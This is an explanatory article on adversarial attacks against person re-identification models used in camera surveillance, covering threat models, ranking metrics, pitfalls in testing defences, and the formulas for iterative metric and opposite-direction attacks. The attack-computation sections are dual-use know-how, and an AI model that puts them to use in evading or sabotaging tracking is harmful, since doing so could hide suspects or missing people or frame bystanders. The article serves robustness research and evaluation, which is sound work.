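# Adversarial attacks on person re-identification models, and defences against them

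## How person re-identification works and where an attack enters

Person re-identification (re-ID) is the task of finding images of the same person across cameras whose views do not overlap. Given a picture of someone at a station entrance, a re-ID system searches footage from the platforms, or from a more distant street, for other pictures of that person. It compares whole bodies rather than faces, so it relies mostly on clothing, build, hair and bags, and can work on footage in which no face is visible. A match links two images but does not provide the person's name.

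An adversarial attack on re-ID deliberately changes an image, or the clothes that a camera films, so that the system misses a true match or reports a false one. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) described *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* as the first systematic study of such attacks that they knew of. They considered that criminals might use an attack to hide in a database, and that people with sensitive identities might use one to protect themselves from tracking.

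### From camera to ranked list

A re-ID search begins with a detector, a separate network that draws boxes around the people in a full video frame and gives each box a confidence score. The system discards boxes with low scores and crops the frame to each of the others. Each crop shows one person from head to foot.

The re-ID network then turns the crop into an embedding, a vector of perhaps two thousand numbers. The individual numbers need not mean anything to a human, but two crops of the same person should give vectors that are close together, and crops of different people should give vectors that are far apart. Distance is usually measured as squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. Bai and colleagues first scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the squared distance equal to 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.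 Sorting by smallest distance therefore gives the same order as sorting by greatest similarity.

The image that starts the search is the query, and the stored images are the gallery. The system computes the distance from the query to every gallery image and sorts the gallery images from nearest to farthest. The output is only a ranked list, so a person or another program has to decide whether any of those images show the person in the query.

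Lumeo, a video analytics company, describes this whole chain in the publicity for its Appearance Search product, which uses the standard architecture. Its re-ID models compute an embedding for every person detected on every camera, and the software indexes the embeddings as they arrive. An operator can click on a person in a recording, upload a photograph or type a description to get a timeline of matching clips with places and times.

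A search of this kind usually takes more than one query. According to 경향신문's *치매 어르신 실종 2시간 만에 발견”…AI 실종자 고속검색 시스템 성과*, staff at a control centre in Seoul's Yeongdeungpo district looked for a missing person with dementia by first checking old footage to see what the person was wearing. They entered that description and found the person wandering near a park. The person had moved on by the time officers arrived, so the staff repeated the search until they found the person on a camera near a market, three minutes away by patrol car. The whole search took about two hours. Each step depended on the one before it, so a missed match at the wrong moment could have made the staff lose track of the person.

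In other systems, no operator looks at the list. When someone enters one camera's view, a tracking program compares their embedding with those of people who recently left other cameras' views, and joins two tracks if the embeddings are close enough. An error goes directly into the record of where a person went.

### Police and city use

The best-documented American case is Veritone's Track. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reported that the tool had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities, and that US attorneys at the Department of Justice began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024. Users search by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories, and the tool assembles a timeline across separate videos. When the article was published, it worked only on recorded footage.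 Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said it was meant to help investigators where the law does not let them track faces. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter is about as easy to follow this way as by face.

Track is directly linked to re-ID research. When Veritone launched the tool, then called Tracker, it credited the re-ID technology of Vision Semantics, a company it had just bought. Queen Mary University of London, which spun off Vision Semantics, gives the same account and dates the purchase to the third quarter of 2022. Veritone says the software detects people, stores the detections, and returns the ones that best match a person of interest for a user to review.

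South Korean police and cities use similar searches for missing people. *In a first in South Korea, AI locates missing person*, in The Korea Herald, reports that police in Anyang entered a missing man's photograph and a description of his grey T-shirt and black trousers, and located him in a park within three hours of the report. 강 (2026), in *빨간 옷 영상 입력하자마자”… CCTV 1만 9000여대 10초 만에 실종자 찾아냈다*, reported that a larger platform in the island province of Jeju searches 19,734 cameras in about ten seconds, and that between June 2024 and October 2026 it supported police searches for 286 people and helped to find 29 of them. That rate of about one in ten gives some idea of what the technology contributes in practice, but it doesn't measure matching accuracy, since a missing person may never have passed a camera.

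In Aberdeen, Police Scotland (2024) is trying out BriefCam software on around 100 cameras from 14 September to 14 December 2026, according to a later update to its consultation page. Officers can search for "red jacket", for example, but have no access to face recognition in the pilot. A human double-checks every match.

Searching by description differs from searching by image, but the public accounts tend not to distinguish them. A description search can run on labels such as "red top" that a separate classifier attaches to each crop. Neither the Jeju nor the Aberdeen account mentions embeddings. An attack that moves an embedding a long way might not change these labels, so anyone who claims that a pattern or a filter defeats a police system needs to know which kind of search the police run.

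### Training, and the classifier that disappears

Developers train a re-ID network on crops labelled by identity, such as thirty images of person 1 and twelve of person 2. During training, the network consists of an encoder, which computes the embedding, and a classifier, which predicts which training identity the embedding belongs to.

Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and classifier together to lower the total cross-entropy loss. For each image, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct person. The loss is about 0.1 when q = 0.9 and about 2.3 when q = 0.1. The encoder learns to place images of one person in roughly the same region, because the classifier could not separate the identities otherwise.

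Triplet loss works on the distances themselves. It takes three images at a time: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* that shows the same person, and a negative *n* that shows somebody else. With *d* for the distance between two embeddings and *m* for a fixed margin, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

Suppose the margin is 0.3, the positive lies at distance 0.5 and the negative at 0.6. The negative is farther away by only 0.1, so the loss is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training moves the negative farther away and the positive closer. Once the gap reaches 0.3, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects training.

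Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with each of the two losses separately, and cross-entropy produced a clearly better model on their test data. Many developers now train with the sum of the two losses. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat this as ordinary training in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*.

The developers then discard the classifier, because it has one output for each person in the training set and none for the new people the system will be used on. The encoder can still produce embeddings for new people. The developers assume that the features that separated the training identities, such as colours, proportions and the outline of a bag, will separate new ones too.

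Most early work on adversarial examples concerned classifiers, where an attack succeeds by pushing an image over the boundary between two classes. Bai and colleagues point out that two images can both cross such a boundary and still be as close to each other as before. The class prediction is then wrong, but the re-ID system does not use it, so the search still returns the right person. They therefore attack the distance between images directly instead of the training loss, and call this a metric attack.

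### Test data and scores

Researchers mostly use three public datasets. Market-1501 contains 1,501 people, split almost evenly between training and testing, with 12,936 training images, 19,732 gallery images and 3,368 queries. DukeMTMC-reID has 36,411 images from 8 cameras, split into 16,522 training images, 17,661 gallery images and 2,228 queries. MSMT17 is the largest, with 126,441 cropped images of 4,101 people from 15 indoor and outdoor cameras.

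The Duke images come from a surveillance dataset filmed on the Duke University campus. The university took the dataset offline in 2019 after criticism that it showed students who had not consented to such use. Copies stayed in circulation, and Zhou and colleagues still reported results on it in 2025. An organisation choosing a test set today has good reason to pick another.

Zhou and colleagues also note that the crops in both Market-1501 and the Duke set come from video, so many images of one person are near-copies of each other, and some people have many more images than others. Models trained on these datasets recognise some identities much better than others, and an average over all queries hides this.

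Two scores, rank-1 and mean average precision (mAP), summarise a test. Rank-1 is the share of queries for which the nearest gallery image shows the right person. mAP takes account of all the correct images. For each query, the gallery images are ranked from nearest to farthest, and the precision at each correct image is the number of correct images found so far divided by the position in the ranking. The mean of these fractions is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all queries.

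In this example, the gallery has five images, two of which show the person in the query. Those two rank first and third before an attack. The other rows show how different attacks might change the ranking.

| Positions of the two correct images | Nearest image correct? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (before the attack) | yes | (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83 |
| 1 and 5 | yes | (1/1 + 2/5)/2 = 0.70 |
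| 2 and 3 | no | (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58 |
| 4 and 5 | no | (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.33 |

Measured by rank-1, the third row is a complete success for the attacker, but an operator who looks at the first three results still finds the person twice. In the second row, rank-1 is unchanged even though one correct image has dropped to the bottom of the list. When an operator reviews the results, the number of correct images remaining in the first ten or twenty places is often a more useful measure, but papers do not always include it.

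Gallery size also affects the score. In the last row, the two correct images are ranked last, but the score is still 0.33 because the list is so short. If the same two images were ranked last in Market-1501's gallery of 19,732 images, the score would be less than 0.0001. An mAP measured under attack on a small in-house gallery is therefore not comparable to a published one.

On clean images, Zhou and colleagues measured 92.01% rank-1 and 78.49% mAP for an ordinary ResNet-50 on Market-1501, and 83.80% and 68.83% on the Duke set. Bai and colleagues had reported 91.30% and 77.52% for the same kind of network on Market-1501 six years earlier. The figures barely differ because this network is a standard baseline, which attack and defence papers use so that their results can be compared. More specialised re-ID models could already do better in 2019, when Bai and colleagues got 93.17% and 82.50%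 from one called Mancs.

### How a small change moves an embedding

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In the opening illustration of their paper, Bai and colleagues compare a query with two gallery images, one of the same person and one of somebody else. The similarities are 0.829 and 0.120, respectively. After they add imperceptible noise to the gallery images, the similarities become 0.105 and 0.803, so the stranger ranks above the right person.

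The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most an attacker may change any single value in an image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8/255, each value can change by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the image by up to this amount.

The attacker chooses the changes using the gradient, which training uses to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss. In an attack, the weights stay fixed and the gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it a little would increase or decrease the distance to another image of the same person. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, raising or lowering every value by the full budget in whichever direction increases the distance.

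A crop of 256 by 128 pixels contains 98,304 values. Changing any one of them by 8 has a tiny effect on the embedding, but the attacker chooses the sign of every change so that the effects add up to a large one. Random noise of the same strength pushes the embedding in thousands of unrelated directions, and most of these effects cancel out.

A single large step can be inaccurate because the gradient describes the network only near the starting point. The iterative version takes smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and resetting any value that exceeds the budget to the limit. This usually gives a much stronger attack for the same budget. An attacker who wants to match a chosen stranger uses the same procedure to reduce the distance to that person's image instead of increasing a distance.

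In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an iterative attack of this kind, with full knowledge of the model's weights and a perturbation budget of 8/255, cut the undefended ResNet-50's rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 92.01% to 1.95% and its mAP from 78.49% to 1.25%. The result assumes that the attacker can compute gradients through the model under attack and write exact pixel values into the crop. These are strong assumptions, and someone who walks past a camera in a printed shirt can do neither.

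### Fooling the detector is a different attack

Much of the publicity about clothing that defeats surveillance cameras concerns attacks on the detector, the stage before re-ID. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues printed a repeating pattern on polyester and had it made into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. They optimised the pattern to lower the detector's confidence score for the box around the wearer. When the score falls below the threshold, the system discards the box, so it makes no crop, computes no embedding and adds no image of the wearer from that frame to the gallery. Since a camera may catch any part of a garment from any side, they designed every patch of the pattern to have this effect.

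A re-ID attack changes the embedding of a person's image without affecting detection. The detector still finds the person, and the crop is added to the gallery as usual. But a search for that person ranks the crop too low to be noticed, or a search for someone else returns it. An operator can still find the person by scrolling far enough through the results or watching the original video.

Success against one stage is not evidence of success against the other. The detector attack lowers the score of one box in one frame, whereas the re-ID attack has to change how two images compare, usually from different cameras and in different light. The standard re-ID datasets cannot be used to test detector attacks because their images are already cropped. In a trial with real cameras, the two effects are easy to confuse because in both cases the wearer does not appear in the search results. To distinguish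 them, the tester has to count the frames in which the detector found the wearer, then check where those crops rank.

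## Defining a robustness test: who attacks, what they control and what counts as success

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, attacks almost completely defeated a ResNet-50, but this result depended on strong assumptions about what the attacker knew and could access. Different assumptions would have produced a different score for the same model. Security researchers call such a set of assumptions a threat model, and nobody can interpret a robustness score without one.

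### What the attacker can change

An attacker can interfere with the query, the stored gallery, the video feed or the clothes that the cameras film.

The query is often a crop from the system's own recordings, which the person shown cannot alter. An outsider can influence it only when the operator uploads a photograph from elsewhere, such as a website where the person has posted altered pictures. To change images already in the gallery, an attacker needs write access to them, so in practice the attacker must be an intruder or an insider. Someone who controls the connection between camera and server can alter frames before the system stores them, which affects both the gallery and any query later cropped from those frames. But a change of a few brightness levels per pixel may not survive the cropping, resizing and perhaps compression that follow. Most tests of pixel-level attacks skip these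 stages and alter the finished crop.

Anyone with this much access could also use cruder methods, such as removing the person from the image. *advPattern* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) mentions this option and calls control over query and gallery images unrealistic. A subtle perturbation is worth the trouble only if missing or visibly damaged footage would raise an alarm. Pixel-level tests are still useful to developers because they are easy to repeat and show how readily an embedding changes.

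An adversarial pattern worn on clothing requires no access at all, but it appears in both the query and the gallery. If it moves both embeddings in the same direction by the same amount, they remain as close as before. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore optimised their pattern to make images from different cameras less alike. A pixel-level attacker usually alters only one of the two images, so does not face this problem.

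Some work falls between digital and physical attacks. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, designed a patch with printing in mind and trained it with random warps and blur. In their experiments, however, they paste the patch digitally into the query image at a random position, not necessarily on the person's clothes.

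### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. Papers use "black-box" much more loosely. For Bai and colleagues, it means the attacked model differs in structure, weights or both from the surrogate used to create the attack. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) also withhold the target's training data from the attacker. Claudel and colleagues test their patch on a ResNet-50 that played no part in creating it, but they trained that model on the same dataset and with the same losses as the surrogate, advantages that an outsider attacking a commercial product would not have.

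The distance function matters too. When Bai and colleagues computed an attack for Euclidean distance and then ranked the gallery with XQDA, a learned metric, the attack did less damage. They compare this to a black-box attack, although the network had not changed.

Some attackers know nothing about the model but can see its outputs. Zhou and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the numbers a model returns, from decision-based attacks, which use only its final decisions. In re-ID, a user with a login might alter a photograph, search with it, read the similarity scores and try again. If the screen shows only the order of the results, each search gives the user less information. Someone without a login has to build the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target model.

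### Which images the attacker holds

A metric attack needs a guide, which is a reference embedding to move the image's embedding away from or towards. In *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch call it a pushing guide if it comes from an image of the same person and a pulling guide if it comes from an image of someone else. They note that pictures of other people are easy to get, but more pictures of the same person may not be available. This is an obstacle for an attacker altering a stranger's image, but hardly for one altering their own.

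Having no other images to use as guides does little to stop an attacker who has the model's weights. In a white-box test on Market-1501, Bouniot and colleagues reduced mAP from 76.02% to 2.34% using only the original version of the attacked image as a guide. With several guides of both kinds, they reduced it to 0.53%.

The choice of guide can involve a strong assumption about what the attacker has seen. Bai and colleagues push each gallery image away from the query, so their attacker must already have the picture the operator will search with. Bouniot and colleagues alter the query instead and take their guides from the other queries, so their attacker never needs to see the gallery. In *advPattern*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the attacker knows neither the query nor the gallery, because investigators copy the footage and choose a picture only after an incident. This attacker can prepare,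 however, by hiding cameras beside the surveillance cameras and taking pictures of themselves from the same positions.

### Evasion, impersonation and who is harmed

An evasion attack succeeds when the system fails to match a person to other images of themselves. A test would give the same score to a suspect avoiding arrest and a person avoiding a stalker with access to the cameras, because both would use the same attack. One correct match on one camera may be enough to expose either of them, so an average success rate over many images can overstate how useful the attack is.

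An attacker may hide someone else from the results. For example, somebody with write access to the gallery could alter a missing person's images so that a police search fails to find that person. Evasion can also harm bystanders, because it moves somebody else's image to the top of the list. Bai and colleagues note that the attacker cannot predict whose image that will be.

In an impersonation attack, the attacker chooses whom the system mistakes them for. That person may then have to explain why they were matched to a place they never visited. A human operator would catch some of these errors that an automatic tracker would miss. In one example from Bai and colleagues, the attacked system returned pictures of men for a query that showed a woman.

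Papers define successful impersonation differently. Wang, Zheng and colleagues require the attacker's own images to drop out of the first K results and the chosen person's image to appear among them. Claudel and colleagues require only that the similarity to the chosen person exceeds a threshold. In their test on a ResNet-50, the patch raised the average similarity to the target from 66% to 77% and lowered the similarity to the original person from 85% to 76%. This left the altered image about equally close to both people, so a search might well return both. Many of these cases could meet the threshold definition but fail the stricter one.

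### Assumptions in the main papers

The table shows the main settings in five attack papers and in Zhou and colleagues' defence paper, whose results come up often below. The limit is the perturbation budget on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Paper | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Images the attacker holds | Aim | Limit and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Gallery crops | White-box and black-box | The query | Evasion, impersonation | 5; 6 steps |
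| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | Clothes | White-box | Own photos from each camera position; photos of the target for impersonation | Evasion, impersonation | No pixel limit; up to 700 steps |
| Bouniot and colleagues | Query crops | White-box | None, same person, or same and other people | Evasion | 5; 15 steps |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Crops (their examples show queries) | White-box with training data; black-box without | Labelled images to train a noise generator | Evasion | 16; the generator needs no steps per image |
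| Zhou and colleagues | Query crops | White-box and black-box | Other queries | Evasion | 8 and 10; 16 steps |
| Claudel and colleagues | A digital patch on the query | White-box; black-box with the same training data | The query; a photo of the target for impersonation | Evasion, impersonation | Patch area only; one pass of a generator |

Only *advPattern* restricts the attacker to clothing, and its attacker has the model's weights. None of the six papers uses as its main test the case most people imagine, in which someone who knows nothing about the system puts on a printed shirt.

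### What counts as success

If the gallery contains only one correct image, an attack that moves it out of first place makes an automatic tracker that accepts the nearest image choose the wrong one. An operator who looks at the first 20 images may still find the correct one.

| Position of the correct image | Average precision | Automatic tracker | Operator who views 20 results |
|---|---|---|---|
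| 1 | 1.00 | follows the right person | finds the person |
| 6 | 0.17 | follows somebody else | finds the person |
| 21 | 0.05 | follows somebody else | misses the person |

The drop from first to sixth place defeats the tracker but only delays the operator by a few seconds. Average precision falls by 0.83 in that drop but by only 0.12 in the drop from sixth to 21st place, which does defeat the operator. A large fall in mAP is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work against a human search. To test for that, the tester should set K to the number of results that operators actually view and count how often the correct image ranks below K.

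Published results show the same gap. Wang, Wang and colleagues attacked the AlignedReID model on Market-1501 with a budget of 10. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 91.8% to 24.4%, but 46.6% of queries still had a correct image among the first ten results.

Most people appear in a gallery more than once, which makes evasion harder. Under the formal definition in *advPattern*, an attack succeeds if a single pair of images ranks below K. In the paper's experiments, however, the gallery holds 12 images of the attacker from other cameras, and an operator needs to see only one of them. If each image had a 90% chance of falling below K, independently of the rest, all 12 would do so in only 28% of searches. The chances are not actually independent, because all the images show the same pattern, so the tester should count whole searches rather than pairs.

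Ranks also don't measure absolute distance. A tracker joins two tracks only if their embeddings are close enough, so an attack can break a track while rank-1 stays perfect. A test of such a system can fix the false-acceptance rate and measure how many true matches remain. This rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as matches. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) does this for faces at rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Against a gallery of 20,000 images of other people, these rates would produce about 20, 2 and 0.2 false matches per search. An attack result at one in 1,000 is therefore weak evidence about a system set to one in 100,000.

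Models also differ in how well they work before an attack, so Bai and colleagues report the ratio of attacked to clean mAP as well as the attacked mAP. In one of their black-box tests on the Duke dataset, HACNN fell from 64.44% to 41.42% mAP, and Mancs fell from 72.89% to 42.87%. Mancs scored slightly higher under attack, but it had lost 30 points and kept 59% of its clean score, while HACNN had lost 23 points and kept 64%.

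The ratio can also mislead, because a low clean score can raise it. On MSMT17, Zhou and colleagues measured a clean mAP of 18.78% and an attacked mAP of 8.67% for a model with ordinary adversarial training, and 23.38% and 10.58% for their own defence. The first model keeps 46% of its clean score and the second 45%, yet the second scores higher both with and without an attack. A buyer should ask for the clean and attacked scores and calculate the drop and the ratio from them.

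Similar column headings can refer to different measures. Rank-10 is normally the share of queries with at least one correct image among the first ten results, so it can't be lower than rank-1. Claudel and colleagues report 9.2% for "1st" and 3.4% for "10th" in one white-box test, so their "10th" must be a different measure and can't be compared with rank-10 in other papers.

Finally, an attack needs to be compared with a control. In the same white-box test, a patch with random content lowered mAP from 90% to 75%, presumably because it covered part of the picture. Only the drop below 75% is due to the optimised pattern.

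### Why results at different budgets are not comparable

The papers above use budgets of 5, 8, 10 and 16, and *CityGuard* (2026), which proposes a privacy-preserving re-ID system, uses 4. An attacker with a budget of 16 can make every change that is open to an attacker with a budget of 5, and many more. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran one attack on one model at several budgets:

| Budget (ε) | Rank-1 after the attack | mAP after the attack |
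|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The model finds the right person in a quarter of searches at 10, but almost never at 16. If one paper had tested it at 10 and another at 16, a reader might have attributed the difference to a better attack.

No conversion factor can fix this, because which attack works better also depends on the budget. Bouniot and colleagues found that pushing an image away from its own identity works better below a budget of about 5, while pulling it towards the most distant other person works better from there upwards. At very large budgets, even unoptimised noise does damage. When Wang, Wang and colleagues placed uniform random noise with a limit of 40 at random positions, rank-1 accuracy fell to 51.1%.

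Two tests with the same budget of 8/255 may still differ in the number of steps, the size of the crops, the guides and the side of the comparison that the attacker alters. The most useful result is a curve of clean and attacked scores over a range of budgets, with everything else held constant. Extending the curve to a budget of 255/255 also checks the attack itself. At that budget the attacker can replace the whole image, so if a model still finds the right person, the attack is not working properly.

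### Testing a defence

A low score under attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a high score can mean either that the defence is good or that the attack was weak. Most mistakes in testing defences make the attack weaker than it could be.

The most serious mistake is to attack a different system from the one under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and computes the perturbation against the complete defended system. Without an adaptive attack, a defence can seem to work only because it disrupts the attacker's calculation. Suppose a system rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before computing the embedding. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack can't use it to decide how to alter the image. An adaptive attacker calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding, then tests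 the altered image on the real system.

Bouniot and colleagues note that defences which obscure gradients remain open to more specific attacks, as research on image classifiers had shown. They cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by Tramèr and colleagues. They add that Bai and colleagues had tested their re-ID defence only in a black-box setting. The defence failed when Bouniot and colleagues attacked it directly.

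A defence can look almost complete if it is tested only with attack images computed against another model. Zhou and colleagues tested a defended ResNet-50 on Market-1501 with a budget of 8/255. Its mAP was 68.50% on clean images and 65.79% on images they had computed against an undefended ResNet-50, but it fell to 31.99% when they used the same type of attack on the defended model itself.

An attack also needs enough steps. Bai and colleagues reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 7.05% mAP after one step and 0.37% after six. The number and size of the steps must suit the budget. Six steps of size 1 can reach a limit of 5 but fall far short of 16. The tester should keep adding steps until the score stops falling, and repeat the attack from several random starting points in case one fails.

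The objective, meaning the quantity that the attack tries to increase or decrease, can matter more than the number of steps. When Bai and colleagues used their iterative method to attack the class prediction instead of the distance, the model kept 52.93% mAP. A report that names only the method, such as "PGD with 20 steps", is therefore incomplete. Results also vary between distance-based objectives. Zhou and colleagues' defended model kept 50.13%, 37.61% and 31.99% mAP under three of them, with identical budgets and steps. Bouniot and colleagues' best defended model on the same dataset kept between 16.76% and 29.45% at a budget of 5.

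Even the lowest of these averages overstates robustness, since an attacker can choose the best attack for each image. If one attack defeats the first half of the queries and another defeats the second half, each leaves rank-1 at 50%, but together they bring it to zero. For this reason, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a standard set of varied attacks for classifiers. Such tools cannot be used directly on models that output embeddings. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* leaves out a combined robustness score from earlier work partly because the encoder it attacks has no class outputs. A re-ID tester can still run several metric attacks and keep the worst result for each query.

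The last requirement is repetition. Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment three times but reported only the best result, so readers can't see the spread, which they need to judge small differences. Halving the training batch size from 64 to 32 alone raised their baseline's mAP under attack from 28.38% to 30.72%. Their full defence reached 31.99% at the original batch size.

The baseline also needs a fresh run. In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues took the rival defences' scores from an earlier paper, which gave 8.57% for adversarial training of the kind that Bouniot and colleagues had proposed. Their own baseline, a similar model that they trained themselves, scored 28.38%. Their defence is 23 points ahead of the earlier paper's score but less than 4 points ahead of their own baseline.

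The number of queries also limits precision. *CityGuard* reports attacks on 1,000 test images. With a rank-1 score near 50%, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points, compared with 1.7 points for all 3,368 Market-1501 queries. A difference of 2 points between two defences on 1,000 images could easily be due to chance.

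## Computing a perturbation with full access to the model

Most white-box attacks on re-ID models change the image in small steps, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. They differ mainly in the objective they optimize, and a poor objective can waste most of the allowed change.

### Why attacking the class prediction is weak

Bai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 in two ways, using the same iterative method and a budget of 5. Attacking the class prediction cut its mAP from 77.52% to 52.93%, while attacking the distance cut it to 0.367%. The distance attack raised the average squared distance between a query and its correct gallery images from 0.80 to 1.42. For embeddings of length 1, these values correspond to cosine similarities of 0.60 and 0.29.

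Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, trace the weakness to the direction in which a class attack pushes the embedding. The classifier has one weight vector for each training identity and scores an embedding by its dot product with each vector. An attack that lowers the highest score pushes the embedding directly away from the weight vector of the highest-scoring identity. But the person in the query was not in the training set, so that identity is only the one in the training set that looks most like them, perhaps someone with a similar coat. Moving away from it can leave much of the query's similarity to other images of the same person intact.

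The class attack still changes the embedding as a side effect, and with a large budget this does serious damage. On Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-50, the best of three class attacks cut mAP from 70.28% to 17.93% with a budget of 8 and to 3.09% with a budget of 16. With a small budget, however, a tester who runs a standard classifier attack on a re-ID model is likely to overestimate the model's robustness badly.

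### One step of a metric attack

Let *f(x)* be the embedding of image *x* and *g* the guide. For evasion, *g* is the embedding of another image of the same person, and the attack increases the squared distance

$$d(x) = \lVert f(x) - g \rVert^2$$

It starts from the original image and repeats this update:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla d(x_n))\big)$$

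Here ∇d is the gradient, with one entry for each pixel value. The sign function discards the size of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step α, and the clip function keeps the perturbation within the budget.

For impersonation, *g* is an embedding of the chosen person, and the plus sign before α becomes a minus:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla d(x_n))\big)$$

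Bai and colleagues use a step size of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives six steps for a budget of 5 and 20 for a budget of 16. The update works with any distance that has a gradient, not just Euclidean distance.

A model with three pixel values and two numbers in its embedding is small enough to attack by hand. Let *f(x) = Wx*, with

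$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5), \quad g = (0.8,\ 0.9), \quad \varepsilon = 0.05$$

The embedding of *x* is (0.5 − 0.5 + 1.0, 0.5 + 0.5) = (1, 1). It differs from the guide by (0.2, 0.1), so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The gradient is

$$\nabla d(x) = 2W^{\mathsf T}(f(x) - g) = (0.4,\ -0.2,\ 1.0)$$

and its signs are (+, −, +). One step that uses the whole budget turns the image into (0.55, 0.45, 0.55), whose embedding is (1.2, 1.0). The difference from the guide is now (0.4, 0.1), and the squared distance has risen from 0.05 to 0.17. With the signs reversed, as in impersonation, the image becomes (0.45, 0.55, 0.45), its embedding is (0.8, 1.0), and the squared distance falls to 0.01.

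Random noise of the same strength has a much smaller effect. Moving each of the three values up or down by 0.05 gives eight possible combinations, and the squared distance averages 0.07 over all eight.

The attack's advantage over noise grows with the number of pixels. To a first approximation, the attack raises the distance by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, while the typical effect of noise grows only with the square root of the number of entries. If all the entries were equally large, the attack would change the distance about 1.7 times as much as noise for three values, and about 314 times as much for the 98,304 values in a full crop. Real gradients are uneven, so the true ratio is smaller, but it is still large enough for changes of 5 brightness levels to ruin a search.

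In the three-pixel model, a second step would have no effect because the signs would be the same and the clip function would undo any further change. Real networks are not linear, and extra steps make the attack much stronger. In Bai and colleagues' tests, one step reduced the mAP of a ResNeXt-50 from 78.21% to 10.47% and that of a DenseNet-121 from 79.08% to 9.18%, while six steps reduced both to about 0.5%. Training directly on distances with triplet loss did not protect a ResNet-50, whose mAP fell to 0.21%.

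They also tried a version with momentum, which adds each new gradient to a running total and takes the sign of the total. It left the first ResNet-50 with 0.76% mAP, slightly more than the plain version did, but it worked better against models that the attacker had not seen.

### Pushing towards the opposite direction

Bai and colleagues alter the gallery, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a gallery can contain millions of images, so it is much cheaper to alter the query. Their opposite-direction feature attack needs no image other than the query itself. It tries to turn the query's embedding around by minimising

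$$J(x') = \left\lVert \frac{f(x')}{\lVert f(x') \rVert} + \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

where *x* is the original query and *x′* the altered one. The two fractions are the embeddings scaled to length 1. *J* is 4 at the start, when they are identical, and would be 0 if they pointed in opposite directions. A gallery image with a similarity of 0.8 to the original query would then have a similarity of −0.8 to the altered one.

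A standard ResNet-50 cannot completely reverse an embedding. It averages values after setting any negative ones to zero, so no number in the embedding is negative and no two embeddings can have a cosine similarity below 0. But the attack only has to make the correct images less similar to the query than enough images of other people are.

Zheng and colleagues compared the attack with class attacks by measuring mAP on Market-1501 with cosine similarity. The mAP on clean images was 70.28%.

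| Budget (ε) | Class attack, one step | Class attack, iterative | Attack towards the least likely class | Opposite-direction attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.33% | 61.76% | 63.93% | 63.93% |
| 4 | 47.26% | 43.02% | 49.17% | 38.24% |
| 8 | 25.16% | 18.60% | 17.93% | 7.84% |
| 16 | 5.74% | 7.77% | 3.09% | 0.72% |

The opposite-direction attack has no advantage at a budget of 2, but it is clearly the strongest from 4 upwards. It also pushes the correct images much further down the list. At a budget of 16, a correct image appeared in the first ten results for 14.31% of queries after the best class attack, compared with 2.88% after the opposite-direction attack.

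Zheng and colleagues ran the same attacks on an ordinary image classifier. With a budget of 4, the iterative class attack cut its accuracy from 93.14% to 4.98%, while the opposite-direction attack reduced it only to 27.58%. This reversal suggests that the opposite-direction attack does well on re-ID because its objective suits a search by similarity, not because it is stronger in general. *U-Turn* (2023), the longer journal version, tested the idea on five image-retrieval datasets and again found it more successful than class attacks.

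### The Self Metric Attack

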